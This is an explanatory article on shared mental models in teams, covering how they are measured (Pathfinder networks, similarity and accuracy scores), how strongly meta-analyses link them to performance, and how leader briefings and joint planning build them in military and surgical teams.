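# Shared mental models and team coordination in unfamiliar situations

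## What a shared mental model is and how it is measured

A shared mental model is organised knowledge of a task, team or situation that team members hold in similar form and use to predict events and each other's actions. Psychologists took up the idea around 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinate while saying very little. They have since studied it in military units, software teams and pairs of students at flight simulators, mostly to test whether teams perform better when their members think alike about the work.

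The idea of an individual mental model is older than that of a shared one. In *Team mental models and team performance*, Lim and Klein (2006) take their definition from Rouse and Morris (1986), who studied how people deal with machines and other systems. They define a mental model as the mechanism by which a person describes a system's purpose and form, explains how it works and what state it is in, and predicts its next state. A driver who smells burning on a long descent, suspects the brakes and shifts down a gear is using a mental model. The definition covers the relations between pieces of knowledge as well as the pieces themselves, because knowing about brakes, heat and gears would not help the driver much without connecting them.

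Cannon-Bowers and Salas, who worked on team training for the US Navy, applied the idea of mental models to teams with their co-author Converse in 1990 and developed it in 1993. They had noticed that expert teams "can often coordinate their behavior without the need to communicate" (quoted in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*). To do this, each member must predict what the others will need, and compatible predictions presumably come from compatible knowledge. Adjusting to teammates by anticipating their needs, without a request or an order, is called implicit coordination. Explicit coordination relies on requests, orders and spoken plans, which take time that a team under attack or in a burning building may not have.

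The shared model is a proposed cause here that nobody observes directly, and a well-drilled crew might also stay quiet out of habit. Early support was indirect too. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, describe a 1952 study in which Hemphill and Rush gave members of B-29 bomber crews a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven crewmates. Crews whose members scored higher also received better performance ratings. The exam tested what is now called interpositional knowledge, a member's knowledge of the tasks and needs of the other roles. This is close to a shared mental model, but the exam didn't measure whether two crew members organised their knowledge in the same way.

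### What members hold in common

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that members of an effective team share four mental models. The equipment model covers the technology members use. The task model covers procedures, strategies, possible problems and environmental conditions. The team interaction model covers who is responsible for what and how members usually interact. The team model covers teammates' skills, attitudes and weaknesses.

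Most later researchers use a coarser scheme. Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions on a combat flight simulator. They measured two models for each student, a taskwork model covering the equipment and the task, and a teamwork model covering interaction and teammates. The original four-part scheme remained largely a proposal, and Lim and Klein noted in 2006 that it still needed testing. Mohammed, Hamilton and colleagues, in *Time for temporal team mental models*, added a model of timing, since two people can agree on what to do and how to do it but disagree about when.

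Stout and colleagues suggest that teammates must share knowledge of what each other needs and at what point in the task, but don't all have to know everything. They give the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to understand in detail how the radar works, but does need to know when the scope fails to show a crucial piece of flight information, so as to pass it to the officer without being asked. Stout and colleagues offer this as informed speculation and say that only experiments could show which parts of a model a team has to share.

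Stout and colleagues also separate static knowledge from knowledge in use. Static knowledge, such as facts about the system and the order of steps in a procedure, stays much the same from one mission to the next. Strategic knowledge, such as how to respond to each cue or what to try if the first solution fails, changes as events unfold. They think this is the part a team relies on when conditions shift.

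Researchers distinguish the similarity of team members' mental models from their accuracy. Similarity is how closely the members' models match one another, and accuracy is how closely they match an expert standard or the facts. The two tend to go together, if only because members whose models all match the expert's must also match each other. But members can share a model that is wrong, and a team that agrees on the wrong priorities may coordinate well in pursuing them.

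A different line of research studies transactive memory systems, in which members divide knowledge among themselves and all know who knows what. A surgeon does not need the anaesthetist's knowledge of drugs as long as the surgeon knows whom to ask and trusts the answer. Most real teams presumably need some shared mental models and some transactive memory, but the two research traditions developed separately. Of the 65 studies of team cognition that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled, only four looked at both.

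### Teams and novel situations

Stout and colleagues borrow a strict definition of a team as two or more people who interact and depend on each other in pursuit of a common goal that they value, each with an assigned role, for a limited time. Dependence distinguishes a team from a group. Three firefighters who cannot put out a fire without each other are a team, unlike ten people who do the same job at neighbouring desks. Because the definition also requires a common goal, findings about teams do not necessarily apply to people who have to cooperate while wanting different things.

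A situation can be difficult without being novel. Stout and colleagues list what makes the work of military teams hard, including time pressure, noise, heavy workload, conflicting information and the threat of attack, but a team can face all of these in a situation it has trained for. Resick, Murase and colleagues, in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, describe disruptive events as ones that change what success depends on, so that established ways of working may no longer lead to it. For example, a fire crew working in thicker smoke than usual has a difficult job that needs routine expertise, meaning skill in carrying out learned procedures. If the crew finds burning magnesium, which water makes worse, and nobody has trained it for metal fires, the situation is novel. The crew then needs adaptive expertise, the ability to devise a new response when learned procedures don't fit.

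The distinction matters because a novel situation can make part of a team's shared knowledge out of date for everyone at once. In the magnesium fire, the crew members' taskwork models are as similar as they were an hour earlier but much less accurate. What the members know about each other may still be accurate.

### From ratings to a similarity score

Measurement usually begins with a list of concepts that matter for the team's work. Lim and Klein, who studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army, asked five military experts what makes such teams effective and reduced the answers to 14 statements about taskwork and 14 about teamwork. Within each list, each soldier then rated how related every statement was to every other, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). A list of *n* concepts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so each list required 91 ratings, for a total of 182.

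An algorithm called Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network. It treats the ratings as distances, so the scale is reversed, with 1 meaning closely related and 7 meaning unrelated. Pathfinder keeps the direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts is shorter. In Lim and Klein's illustration, the distance is 1 from A to B, 3 from B to C, and 5 from A to C. Pathfinder removes the direct link between A and C because the route through B has a length of only 4. This is meant to remove weak associations and leave the basic structure of how a person organises the subject.

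Suppose that two firefighters, Ana and Ben, rate five concepts: water supply, ventilation, search, exit route and radio report. Five concepts make ten pairs.

| Pair | Ana's distance | Ana's link | Ben's distance | Ben's link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply – ventilation | 1 | kept | 1 | kept |
| Water supply – search | 5 | dropped | 4 | dropped |
| Water supply – exit route | 6 | dropped | 6 | dropped |
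| Water supply – radio report | 7 | dropped | 3 | kept |
| Ventilation – search | 2 | kept | 2 | kept |
| Ventilation – exit route | 5 | dropped | 5 | dropped |
| Ventilation – radio report | 6 | dropped | 5 | dropped |
| Search – exit route | 1 | kept | 2 | kept |
| Search – radio report | 4 | dropped | 1 | kept |
| Exit route – radio report | 2 | kept | 5 | dropped |

Ana puts water supply and search at distance 5, but the route through ventilation has length 1 + 2 = 3, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. Ben puts water supply and radio report at distance 3. His shortest detour, through ventilation and search, has length 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so Pathfinder keeps the direct link.

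Ana ends up with four links and Ben with five, and they have three in common. The similarity score is *X*/(*T* − *X*), where *X* is the number of common links and *T* is the number of links in both networks added together. The formula subtracts *X* because *T* counts each common link twice. Here the score is 3/(9 − 3) = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The half that they don't share all concerns the radio. Ana connects a radio report with the way out, and Ben connects it with searching rooms and with water. If the radio crackles and the words get lost, Ana may start to withdraw while Ben expects news of a cleared room. (That is a story laid over the numbers. As Lim and Klein concede, the links stand for relatedness only, and nothing in them records what a person thinks causes what.)

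Accuracy is calculated the same way, with an expert's network in place of a teammate's. If an instructor links water supply with ventilation, ventilation with search, and search with exit route and radio report, Ana scores 3/(8 − 3) = 0.6 and Ben scores 4/(9 − 4) = 0.8. The team's accuracy is the average of their scores, 0.7.

For a larger team, researchers compute the similarity score for every pair of members and take the mean. In this literature, "shared" is a matter of degree, and the scores are usually low. Lim and Klein's combat teams averaged 0.20 on both taskwork and teamwork ten weeks after the army had formed them, so two soldiers who spent most of their time together typically had about a fifth of their links in common. Even the three army captains who supplied the expert standard reached only 0.71 with each other on taskwork and 0.59 on teamwork.

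The mean can also hide which members differ most from the rest. Lim and Klein report all 28 pair scores for one team of eight, and these average 0.27. Two of the soldiers score no higher than 0.24 with anyone. Without them, the other six average 0.36. A team whose eight members all partly agree could therefore receive the same mean as a team with six members who agree more closely and two who agree little with anyone, although one would expect the two teams to fail in different ways.

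### How far the method changes the result

There are many alternatives to Pathfinder. Some researchers have members arrange concepts on a map or sort cards into piles, others use questionnaires, and a few have people describe their thinking freely and then code the text. Some skip the networks and correlate two members' raw ratings directly. Using raw ratings instead of Pathfinder seems to make little difference. Across 74 pairs of soldiers, Lim and Klein found a correlation of about 0.88 between the two sets of scores. (For Ana and Ben the raw correlation is 0.55, close to their Pathfinder score of 0.5.) This result does not cover the choice between entirely different methods. Langan-Fox, Code and Langfield-Smith (2000) reviewed the options in *Team mental models* and concluded that the best one was unclear.

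In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) screened 225 studies and kept the 23 that reported enough about similarity and its measurement, covering 1,511 groups in all. They compared how strongly similarity correlated with team process and with team performance. Team process is what members do together, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up. Team performance is how well the team met its objectives. The figures below are average correlations, adjusted for unreliable measures, with the number of samples in brackets. The rows overlap because researchers who collect pairwise ratings may also run Pathfinder on them.

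| Method | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires or rating scales | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |
| Pathfinder networks | 0.31 (3) | 0.31 (5) |
| No attempt to represent structure | 0.05 (9) | 0.32 (9) |

The similarity of teammates' mental models correlates with team performance whichever method researchers use to measure it. It correlates with team process only when the method captures how people organise their knowledge. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that the content of knowledge predicts only performance, while its structure also predicts process. This fits the original theory well, because anticipating a teammate should depend on how one connects pieces of knowledge.

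This conclusion still rests on very few studies. The Pathfinder figure for process comes from three samples totalling 116 groups. The questionnaire figure is close to zero on average, but the estimated range of true correlations behind it runs from −0.52 to 0.43, so results seem to have varied widely between studies. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus advise against fine comparisons between methods until more studies exist, but they stand by the broad point that structure matters.

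A cleaner test is to apply several methods to the same people. Resick and colleagues did this with 56 four-person student teams that ran a city in the computer game SimCity 4. Each student rated how related each pair of key decisions was (for Pathfinder), ranked the same decisions by priority, and rated the importance of each. The three measures of the teams' models hardly agreed, and only the Pathfinder network measure predicted how well the teams adapted and performed. One experiment with students and a game is not conclusive, but it suggests that studies with different methods may not be measuring the same thing, even when they all use the term "shared mental model".

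This bears on an old doubt about the concept. Klimoski and Mohammed (1994) asked in the subtitle of *Team Mental Model* whether it was a construct or a metaphor, and warned that enthusiasm for the "group mind in some modern guise" called for critical work on the concept. Teams do not have minds, so a team's mental model is either a figure of speech or a statistic calculated from the models of individuals. Klimoski and Mohammed still thought the concept could help to explain why some teams do well. Mohammed, Ferzandi and Hamilton later reviewed the evidence in *Metaphor no more* (2010) and, as the title indicates, considered the concept more than a metaphor.

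The answer seems about half right. A score that comes from a stated procedure and correlates with later performance is more than a metaphor. But when three procedures give three different scores for the same team, it is hard to say which one represents the team's model, and the looseness that concerned Klimoski and Mohammed remains. Shafique and Mollaoglu-Scott (2020), in *Shared Mental Models and Inter-organizational AEC Project Teams*, still found varied definitions in the literature. They also found that most studies look at small teams from a single discipline and few look at projects involving several organisations.

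### Reading mismatches from talk

A team in the middle of an emergency has no time or attention to spare for rating 91 pairs of statements. The ratings also measure what members believe about their kind of work in general. Lim and Klein's soldiers, for example, judged how trust relates to open communication weeks before the exercise that tested them. Such a score cannot show that two soldiers disagree at a given moment about whether a bridge is clear.

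In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) try to detect such mismatches from what team members tell each other. Twenty pairs of people looked for targets in a video game over four eight-minute rounds. Both players stood on the same tower. One had written descriptions of the targets but a poor view, and the other had strong binoculars but no descriptions, so they had to talk. A language model then used the transcripts to track each player's beliefs, goals and commitments.

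Kowalyshyn and Scheutz sort the mismatches into four kinds. In a contradiction, the players hold opposite beliefs. In an omission, one player lacks a belief that the other holds. A false belief conflicts with the known facts, and an unsupported belief is one that nothing available can confirm or refute. The twenty pairs produced 1,447 mismatches, between 44 and 176 per pair, and omissions were by far the most common. Many pairs cleared up most of their contradictions by the last round, while their rate of omissions stayed fairly steady.

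The average number of mismatches in the first three rounds correlated at 0.56 with the number in the fourth. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn against reading much into this, because pairs that always have many mismatches, or always few, would produce the same correlation without any deeper pattern. The evidence linking mismatches to performance is even weaker. They compared the target scores of only two pairs, 8 points out of 19 against 5, and the pair with more mismatches did worse. This single comparison could easily be due to chance.

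It is also unclear what should count as a mismatch. The game gave each player half of the information, so many omissions were almost guaranteed. Some surely hurt the team, but others may simply reflect a sensible division of labour. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz allow that a team can tolerate omissions when its members can get the knowledge from each other on demand. A pair with an excellent transactive memory system, in which each player asks for the other's half only when it is needed, could therefore score poorly on a count of mismatches.

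## How strongly shared models predict team performance

Similarity and accuracy scores modestly predict how well a team does, though researchers still disagree about how thinking alike leads to better results. Two studies, one in a laboratory and one in a jungle, give a fair idea of the evidence.

*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* reports a laboratory experiment with pairs of students in a flight simulator. Pairs with more similar taskwork or teamwork models later worked together better, and pairs that worked together better got better results. Once Mathieu and colleagues accounted for team process, similarity no longer predicted performance, a pattern called full mediation. This suggests that similar models help performance only by improving coordination, cooperation and communication. In a similar experiment that the same five researchers published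 in 2005, only the similarity of taskwork models predicted process and performance, according to Lim and Klein.

Lim and Klein tested whether such results hold outside the laboratory. The Singapore Army had assigned recruits to the 71 combat teams at random and given every team the same training, so differences between teams had little to do with soldiers choosing their teammates. Three weeks after the soldiers had rated their pairs of statements, each team spent a day on a jungle circuit of six tasks, such as securing a road junction, laying an ambush and carrying injured comrades to a helicopter landing point. After each task an assessor marked the team from 1 to 7 for efficiency and quality, and Lim and Klein averaged the marks.

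Performance correlated at 0.29 with the similarity of taskwork models and 0.42 with their accuracy. For teamwork models, the correlations were 0.21 for similarity and 0.23 for accuracy. But the teams came from three battalions with different commanders, trainers and assessors, and battalion accounted for 29% of the variance in performance. Taskwork similarity and accuracy together explained another 19%. With battalion held constant, taskwork similarity had a larger weight (0.32) than taskwork accuracy (0.19), so differences between battalions probably explain part of why accuracy had the higher raw correlations.

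Taskwork similarity averaged only 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so most teams scored between about 0.16 and 0.24. Within that range, teams with 0.04 more similarity tended to score about a third of a point higher on the seven-point performance scale. No team came close to a similarity of 0.6, so the study provides no evidence of how teams would perform at that level.

Lim and Klein present their result as a direct link between similarity and performance, unlike the link in the flight simulator study, which was mediated by team process. They suggest that soldiers under time pressure have little chance to coordinate aloud. But they did not measure team process, so their correlations include any effect similarity had through better coordination, and the two studies may well agree. *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships* raises a third possibility.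 Among teams using a simulated construction-planning program, good process improved performance more in those with similar teamwork models. Shared models could have this effect whether or not they also improve process.

### The pooled estimates

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies of team cognition, including work on both shared mental models and transactive memory systems, with a total of 3,738 teams and roughly 18,000 people. After adjusting for unreliable measures, they found an average correlation of 0.38 between team cognition and performance. They estimate that the true correlation falls between 0.17 and 0.59 in 80% of settings, so it varies considerably but is rarely zero.

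The correlation with team performance was 0.31 for objective measures, such as the number of targets destroyed, and 0.44 for subjective ones, such as a supervisor's rating. Raters may give teams credit for working smoothly, which would inflate the subjective figure. Or luck and outside events may blur objective results, in which case the subjective figure is closer to what the team itself contributed. The lower figure is safer to rely on because blurred results would only make it understate the link, while rater bias could make the higher figure overstate it.

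DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also tested whether cognition helps predict performance beyond cohesion (members' attachment to the team) and team process. Cohesion and process together explained 11.6% of the variance in performance, and adding cognition raised this to 18.4%. Cognition had the largest weight of the three, at 0.29, against 0.14 for cohesion and 0.11 for process. We would expect its weight to be close to zero if similarity affected performance only through process, as in the flight simulator. However, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus took three of the six correlations behind these results from their own data and three from other people's meta-analyses, so no single set of teams supplied all the measurements.

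### Thinking alike or knowing whom to ask

The figure of 0.38 combines two kinds of knowledge. The correlation with performance was 0.32 for shared mental models alone (0.30 for similarity and 0.34 for accuracy) and 0.44 for transactive memory.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus find this intuitive. In a team that combines several specialties, it is more important for members to know their own field and whom to consult about the rest than for everyone to know the same things.

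Another possible explanation is that the two research traditions measure different things in different ways. In the usual transactive memory questionnaire, members rate how specialised their knowledge is, how far they trust each other's expertise and how well the team coordinates. Members of a team that is doing well will tend to rate the last two generously. The 2010 data give this explanation some support. The correlation with performance was 0.47 when researchers used the broader measure, but 0.35, barely above the figure for shared mental models, when they measured only specialisation. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn that differences in method, sample and setting confound the comparison.

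Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork: a continuation*, nearly doubled the database to 128 studies. The overall correlation held up at 0.35, but the earlier ranking reversed, with shared mental models now predicting performance more strongly than transactive memory (0.39 versus 0.29). They suggest that today's specialised and scattered teams depend more on a common understanding of the problem.

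A few years' change in working life seems unlikely to explain such a large shift. If all the 2010 samples are still in the database, the transactive memory samples added since then must average about 0.17 before adjustment, compared with 0.37 for the old ones, and the added samples on shared mental models must average about 0.37, compared with 0.28. The sample counts for the two groups are also reversed between the text and the results table, which lowers confidence in the findings. When the same five researchers wrote about the subject again in 2021, with a sixth colleague, they still cited the 2010 ranking. It is probably best to treat the question of which better predicts team performance as undecided. *Measurement Matters* (2026), a meta-analysis of transactive memory and team outcomes in press at *Small Group Research*, may help clarify the figure for transactive memory.

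### Why the link looks weaker in action teams

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expected shared mental models to matter most for action teams, such as combat units and surgical teams, whose members must coordinate their physical actions under time pressure. The models predicted process better in action teams (0.33) than in decision-making teams such as management boards (0.15). But they predicted performance less well in action teams (0.25) than in decision-making teams (0.40) or project teams, such as groups of engineers designing a product (0.52).

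Shared models predict performance less well when team members depend heavily on each other. One suggested explanation is that shared models affect performance partly through team processes in these teams, and more directly in others. This explains why shared models are more strongly linked to process in highly interdependent teams, but not why they are less strongly linked to performance, since a simple correlation includes the indirect effect.

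Other explanations seem more promising, although nobody has tested them properly. Action teams have drills, ranks and checklists, which can keep members coordinated even when their mental models differ. Researchers may also score action teams more often on objective measures, which give lower correlations for shared mental models overall (0.26, against 0.42 for subjective measures). Some of the gap may also be noise. The figure for project teams comes from three samples with 100 teams in all, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.81. The figure for action teams, 0.25, is the one to use for crews and emergency responders. It comes from 20 samples with 1,120 teams, and the results vary little more between samples than chance would produce.

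### Conditions that raise or lower the correlation

Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, pooled 107 studies of 7,778 teams and again found an average correlation of 0.35. They mainly wanted to know when the correlation rises or falls. They reasoned that cognition should matter most where a team has few other things to hold it together, such as a clear chain of command or members with similar backgrounds. The table gives the adjusted correlations with performance and, in brackets, the number of samples.

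| Feature of the team | Higher correlation | Lower correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, age, ethnicity | Mixed: 0.42 (8) | Similar: 0.32 (12) |
| Dependence on outsiders | High: 0.41 (17) | Low: 0.32 (66) |
| Authority | Shared: 0.35 (74) | Clear leader: 0.28 (13) |
| Working hours | Same time: 0.36 (70) | Different times: 0.22 (6) |
| Location | Same place: 0.35 (62) | Dispersed: 0.27 (3) |

The first three rows fit the reasoning. A team that constantly deals with outsiders has a weak boundary and few settled habits, so it has more to gain from members who understand the work in the same way. The last two rows contradict it. Niler and colleagues had predicted that scattered teams would depend more on cognition because their members rarely see each other. (The abstract reports the higher figures for dispersed teams, but the results tables show them for teams that share a time and place.)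 They now suggest that chat logs and shared documents partly replace cognition, or that teams that must work side by side have the jobs that need it most. Either could be right, but if the reasoning can also explain the opposite of what it predicted, it needs a new test. *Understanding Shared Mental Models in Virtual Teams* (2025), a systematic review of research since 2004, still describes shared models as crucial for teams that work at a distance.

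Niler and colleagues checked whether each of these differences remained once they allowed for the kind of cognition studied and how researchers had measured it. Dispersion in time and place still mattered. Dependence on outsiders fell just short of statistical significance, and mixed membership and shared authority added nothing, although the test for mixed membership used little data. Professional background had made no reliable difference even before these adjustments. The time a team had been together made no reliable difference either, with a correlation between 0.30 and 0.38 whether members had known each other for hours or years.

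### What a correlation of 0.35 amounts to

Squaring the correlation of 0.35 gives about 0.12, so differences in team cognition account for roughly 12% of the variance in performance. The rest comes from other factors, including skill, equipment, leadership and luck.

If two teams are drawn at random, a correlation of 0.35 means that the team with the better cognition score will also perform better about 61 times in 100, assuming that both scores follow a bell curve. For shared mental models in action teams, where the correlation is 0.25, the figure is about 58. With a correlation of zero, it would be 50. The first two figures would be slightly lower in practice, because the correlations are adjusted to estimate what perfect measures would show.

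If the relationship is causal, an average team that improved its cognition by one standard deviation could expect to move from the 50th percentile of performance to about the 64th. Earlier meta-analyses found similar correlations with performance for cohesion (0.32) and process (0.29). A gain of this size would be worthwhile for an organisation with hundreds of crews, but it would only slightly improve one crew's odds on a single bad night.

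### How far to trust the numbers

The largest doubt is whether the relationship is causal. Success may lead teams to think alike, and Niler and colleagues leave the direction open. Both of the studies at the start of this section measured mental models before performance, which makes it hard to argue that the results produced the models. There could still be a common cause, such as a good sergeant who both gives a team similar models and improves its marks on the jungle circuit.

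DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found nearly the same correlation between shared models and performance in experiments (0.31) as in other studies (0.32), which they take as a sign that the findings generalise. This gives less support for causation than it appears to, because an experimenter may change the training or the workload but then only measure the resulting mental models and correlate them with performance. Only experiments that make some teams' models more alike, and then check that this is what raised performance, can show that shared models improve performance.

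The highest figures should also be read with the most caution. Niler and colleagues write that as much as 25% of the performance of self-managing teams depends on how much members believe they think alike. They get this figure by squaring a correlation of 0.50 and treat the relationship as causal, but members may simply feel more like-minded when their team is doing well. The sample counts are also inconsistent, as the breakdown that produced the 0.50 lists 59 samples of teams with a clear leader, while the main results list 13.

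Publication bias is harder to judge. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus searched for dissertations and conference papers as well as journal articles, and calculated that it would take 179 missing studies with null results to lower the correlation for shared mental models to 0.05. But 0.05 is close to zero, and by the same formula, about 20 such studies would lower the correlation from 0.32 to 0.20. In a field this size, the search could plausibly have missed 20 studies. Some of Niler and colleagues' comparisons are even more sensitive to missing studies. For dispersed teams, 13 null studies would reduce the correlation to 0.05.

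Of the samples behind the 2010 performance estimate, 37 came from laboratories and 20 from the field. Lim and Klein describe the typical laboratory team as two or three people who do a fairly simple, well-defined task for a short time. The average correlation between shared models and performance was 0.32 in both settings, so small artificial teams do not seem to have inflated it. But most of the field studies looked at teams doing their usual work, and the army's six tasks were all standard for a small infantry unit.

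None of the three meta-analyses separates familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. In 2010, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus listed adaptation as a subject for future research, and in 2017 Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues were still asking when cognition matters more for teams in constantly changing conditions. The correlation of 0.35 therefore mainly describes teams whose members broadly knew what kind of job they faced. Most of the evidence about unfamiliar situations has to come from the few experiments that confront teams with something new. In one of the best known, by Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), shared models mattered more in the novel setting than in the routine one.

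## Planning and leader briefings before the task

A leader who briefs a team before a task tries to give its members similar mental models instead of waiting for shared experience to produce them. Experimenters can also use briefings to test whether shared models cause better performance, by giving some teams a better briefing than others.

Zaccaro and colleagues (2001), in *Team leadership*, describe how a briefing should work. The leader first gathers information from outside the team to understand the problem, including the limits that resources and the wider organisation impose. The leader then uses this understanding, along with knowledge of the members' abilities, to work out who should do what. Finally, the leader has to explain the problem and the plan to the team, and even a perfect plan fails if the leader explains it badly. A successful explanation gives members similar and accurate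 expectations about their own roles and everyone else's.

In a full briefing, which Zaccaro and colleagues call a prebrief, the members also talk. They confirm their strategy, clarify roles, discuss the events they anticipate and agree on which issues matter most for performance. Discussing anticipated events should help most when the plan breaks down. If everyone has heard which signs to watch for and how to respond to each, a member who sees one can guess how the others will interpret it.

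Explaining the reasons for an instruction may help even more. Suppose an officer tells four firefighters to return to the truck if their radios fail. All four will then respond to a dead radio in the same way, but the instruction is useless if fire cuts them off from the truck. If the officer has also explained that the others will look for them there first, each firefighter can consider where the others would look next, and they have a fair chance of choosing the same place.

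### The tank platoon experiment

Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, tested whether briefings have this effect. They formed 237 undergraduates into 79 three-person tank platoons, which carried out missions in a simple computer simulation. They varied the leader's briefing, the team's training in how to interact, and how novel the environment was. They also measured the members' mental models and how they communicated.

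Both the briefings and the interaction training affected members' mental models. According to Zaccaro and colleagues' summary of the experiment, teams whose leaders gave them enriched information about the task developed more similar and more accurate models, and both similarity and accuracy improved later performance. Teams with better models also communicated better. Mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly in novel environments than in routine ones.

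This fits one explanation for the weak link between shared models and performance in action teams, which is that drills and checklists can coordinate people whose models differ. The drills still apply on a routine mission, but on a novel one members have to work out what the others will do, so similar models should help more.

The experiment gives good evidence that a briefing can change mental models, because the researchers controlled which briefing each team received. It gives weaker evidence that the change in models affected performance. An enriched briefing makes members' models more alike, but it also makes each member better informed, and three well-informed people might outperform three badly informed ones even if none of them knew what the others knew. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give every member an equally good briefing but vary its content between members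 in some teams.

The result on novelty also deserves some caution. Showing that a correlation is stronger in one condition than in another takes far more teams than showing that it exists, and 79 is not many. The platoons were student teams playing a low-fidelity game, where a novel environment presumably leaves the controls and the general aim unchanged. A crew facing its first metal fire may find that less of its taskwork model still applies than these students did.

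Burke (1999) used the same simulation to find out which part of a briefing makes it effective. Team members' models were more similar and more accurate when leaders linked signs in the environment to the right responses. Teams adapted best to changing conditions when leaders also explained why each response was right, as in the truck example. Zaccaro and colleagues take this as evidence that reasons produce deeper shared models. But a briefing with reasons may simply contain more information, which would help each member individually.

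### When the team makes the plan

Members can also build similar mental models by planning together. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1999) studied this with a simple simulation called Gunship in *Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance*. Summarising the results in *Command and Control Planning and Teamwork*, Sterling and Lickteig (2000) report that teams that planned better had more similar mental models, offered each other more information before anyone asked for it, and made fewer errors when the workload was high.

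Planning presumably makes implicit coordination easier, because members learn in advance what information each will need and when. How members communicated also separately affected how well they coordinated during busy periods.

However, the better planners may have been more capable people who got on well, which could itself explain why they thought more alike and made fewer errors. A stronger test would randomly assign some teams to plan and others to do something else for the same length of time.

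Sterling and Lickteig looked for the same link in a real military staff. Fourteen US Army officers and sergeants, in four groups, ran one simulated mission a day for six days. After each mission they rated how well they had understood their roles and what information the others needed, while observers rated the teamwork. For each of five kinds of teamwork, Sterling and Lickteig split both sets of ratings into high and low near the middle. The two ratings matched in 71% to 86% of cases, compared with about 50% if they were unrelated.

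Sterling and Lickteig ran no significance tests because each group contributed up to six of the ratings, so the cases were far from independent. The two groups with the better teamwork ratings also contained the most senior and experienced people, whom the commander had picked himself. Experience may well explain both the good planning and the good teamwork.

In the study, one group rated its own planning highest, at 4.31 out of 5, but observers rated its teamwork only about 2.6 out of 7 on average. Its members were relatively junior, and Sterling and Lickteig suspect that they were poor judges of their own planning. People can apparently leave a planning session convinced that they understand each other when they don't, so their confidence is weak evidence that the session worked.

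Whether a leader should present a finished plan or develop one with the team seems to depend on the task. Zaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams with participative leaders, who invite members into the decision, produced more solutions on moderately structured problems, while teams with directive leaders produced more on highly structured ones. In another study, members shared more information when the leader shared responsibility for solving the problem. Novel situations tend to be poorly structured and to depend on knowledge scattered among the members, which is a reason to discuss the plan as a team. That discussion may not happen later, because teams under stress, threat or time pressure tend to leave the thinking to the leader.

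All of this assumes that someone can settle the plan. In a platoon or a squadron, the leader can end an argument about priorities by choosing one, and members who disagree still know what everyone else is working towards. Some of the benefit that these studies credit to the briefing therefore comes from the leader's authority. People who report to different organisations may have no such leader. Authority also carries a risk, because a leader who misunderstands the situation can pass that misunderstanding on to the whole team in a few minutes.

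### Briefings before surgery

Surgical teams hold briefings many times a week on patients who can deteriorate without warning. For *Managing complexity in the operating room*, Göras, Nilsson and colleagues (2020) interviewed 17 surgeons, operating room nurses and nurse anaesthetists from two Swedish hospitals about how they prepare. They interviewed each profession in separate groups.

All three professions described planning for the patient beforehand. They read the patient's record, alone or together, identify the risks and work out what they might need. The nurses plan the equipment around the patient and the particular surgeon's habits. The nurse anaesthetists collect information from the ward, look at the patient and talk to them, then agree a plan with the anaesthesiologist for the scenarios they expect. The surgeons usually know the patient already.

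To prepare for the unexpected, the staff mostly think of ways the plan could fail. One nurse anaesthetist spoke of having a plan B and perhaps a plan C ready before the operation starts. Another imagined an 82-year-old woman awaiting a major operation, dehydrated because she hasn't drunk anything since noon the day before. While positioning her, the nurse finds sweets under her pillow. Patients normally have to fast before an anaesthetic, so the nurse has to reconsider the whole plan. Noticing the sweets in time depends on experience as well as the briefing, because a standard checklist is unlikely to include looking under the pillow.

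The staff also rely on priorities to decide which rules to drop. An operating room nurse explained that the team doesn't scrub the patient before an urgent caesarean or when a patient with a ruptured aorta arrives straight from the emergency room, because saving the patient's life comes before sterility and they can treat an infection later. It is also not the time to argue with a colleague who comes in without a surgical cap. If everyone knows this order of priorities, the team can abandon a procedure together without discussion, whereas someone who knew only the procedure would keep trying to follow it.

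The interviewees had worked as specialists for 22 years on average, and their accounts show what experienced staff believe works. Göras and colleagues did not measure whether team members had similar models or whether their patients did better. Much of the planning takes place within one profession, so a surgeon and a nurse could each prepare carefully and still expect different things. One nurse said talking matters more when a team is not well integrated, because otherwise you get "parts of the team taking it for granted that others are doing it".

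A joint briefing is meant to close this gap. Göras and colleagues cite earlier work that credits short meetings before surgery with improvements in patient safety, communication and teamwork. But these meetings could also help without making team members think more alike, for example by revealing a missing instrument before the first incision.

Many hospitals also use a surgical safety checklist, which the team goes through aloud at set stages of the operation. Whether this builds a shared model seems to depend heavily on the senior team members. Lia, Hammond Mobilio and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualizing the tone of the operating room in practice*, review a study of how teams use the checklist. When senior members visibly took it seriously, the others described themselves as more engaged. The senior members' attitude also affected how willing others were to raise questions and concerns.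 Anyone who feels unable to speak up during the checklist may stay silent for the rest of the operation.

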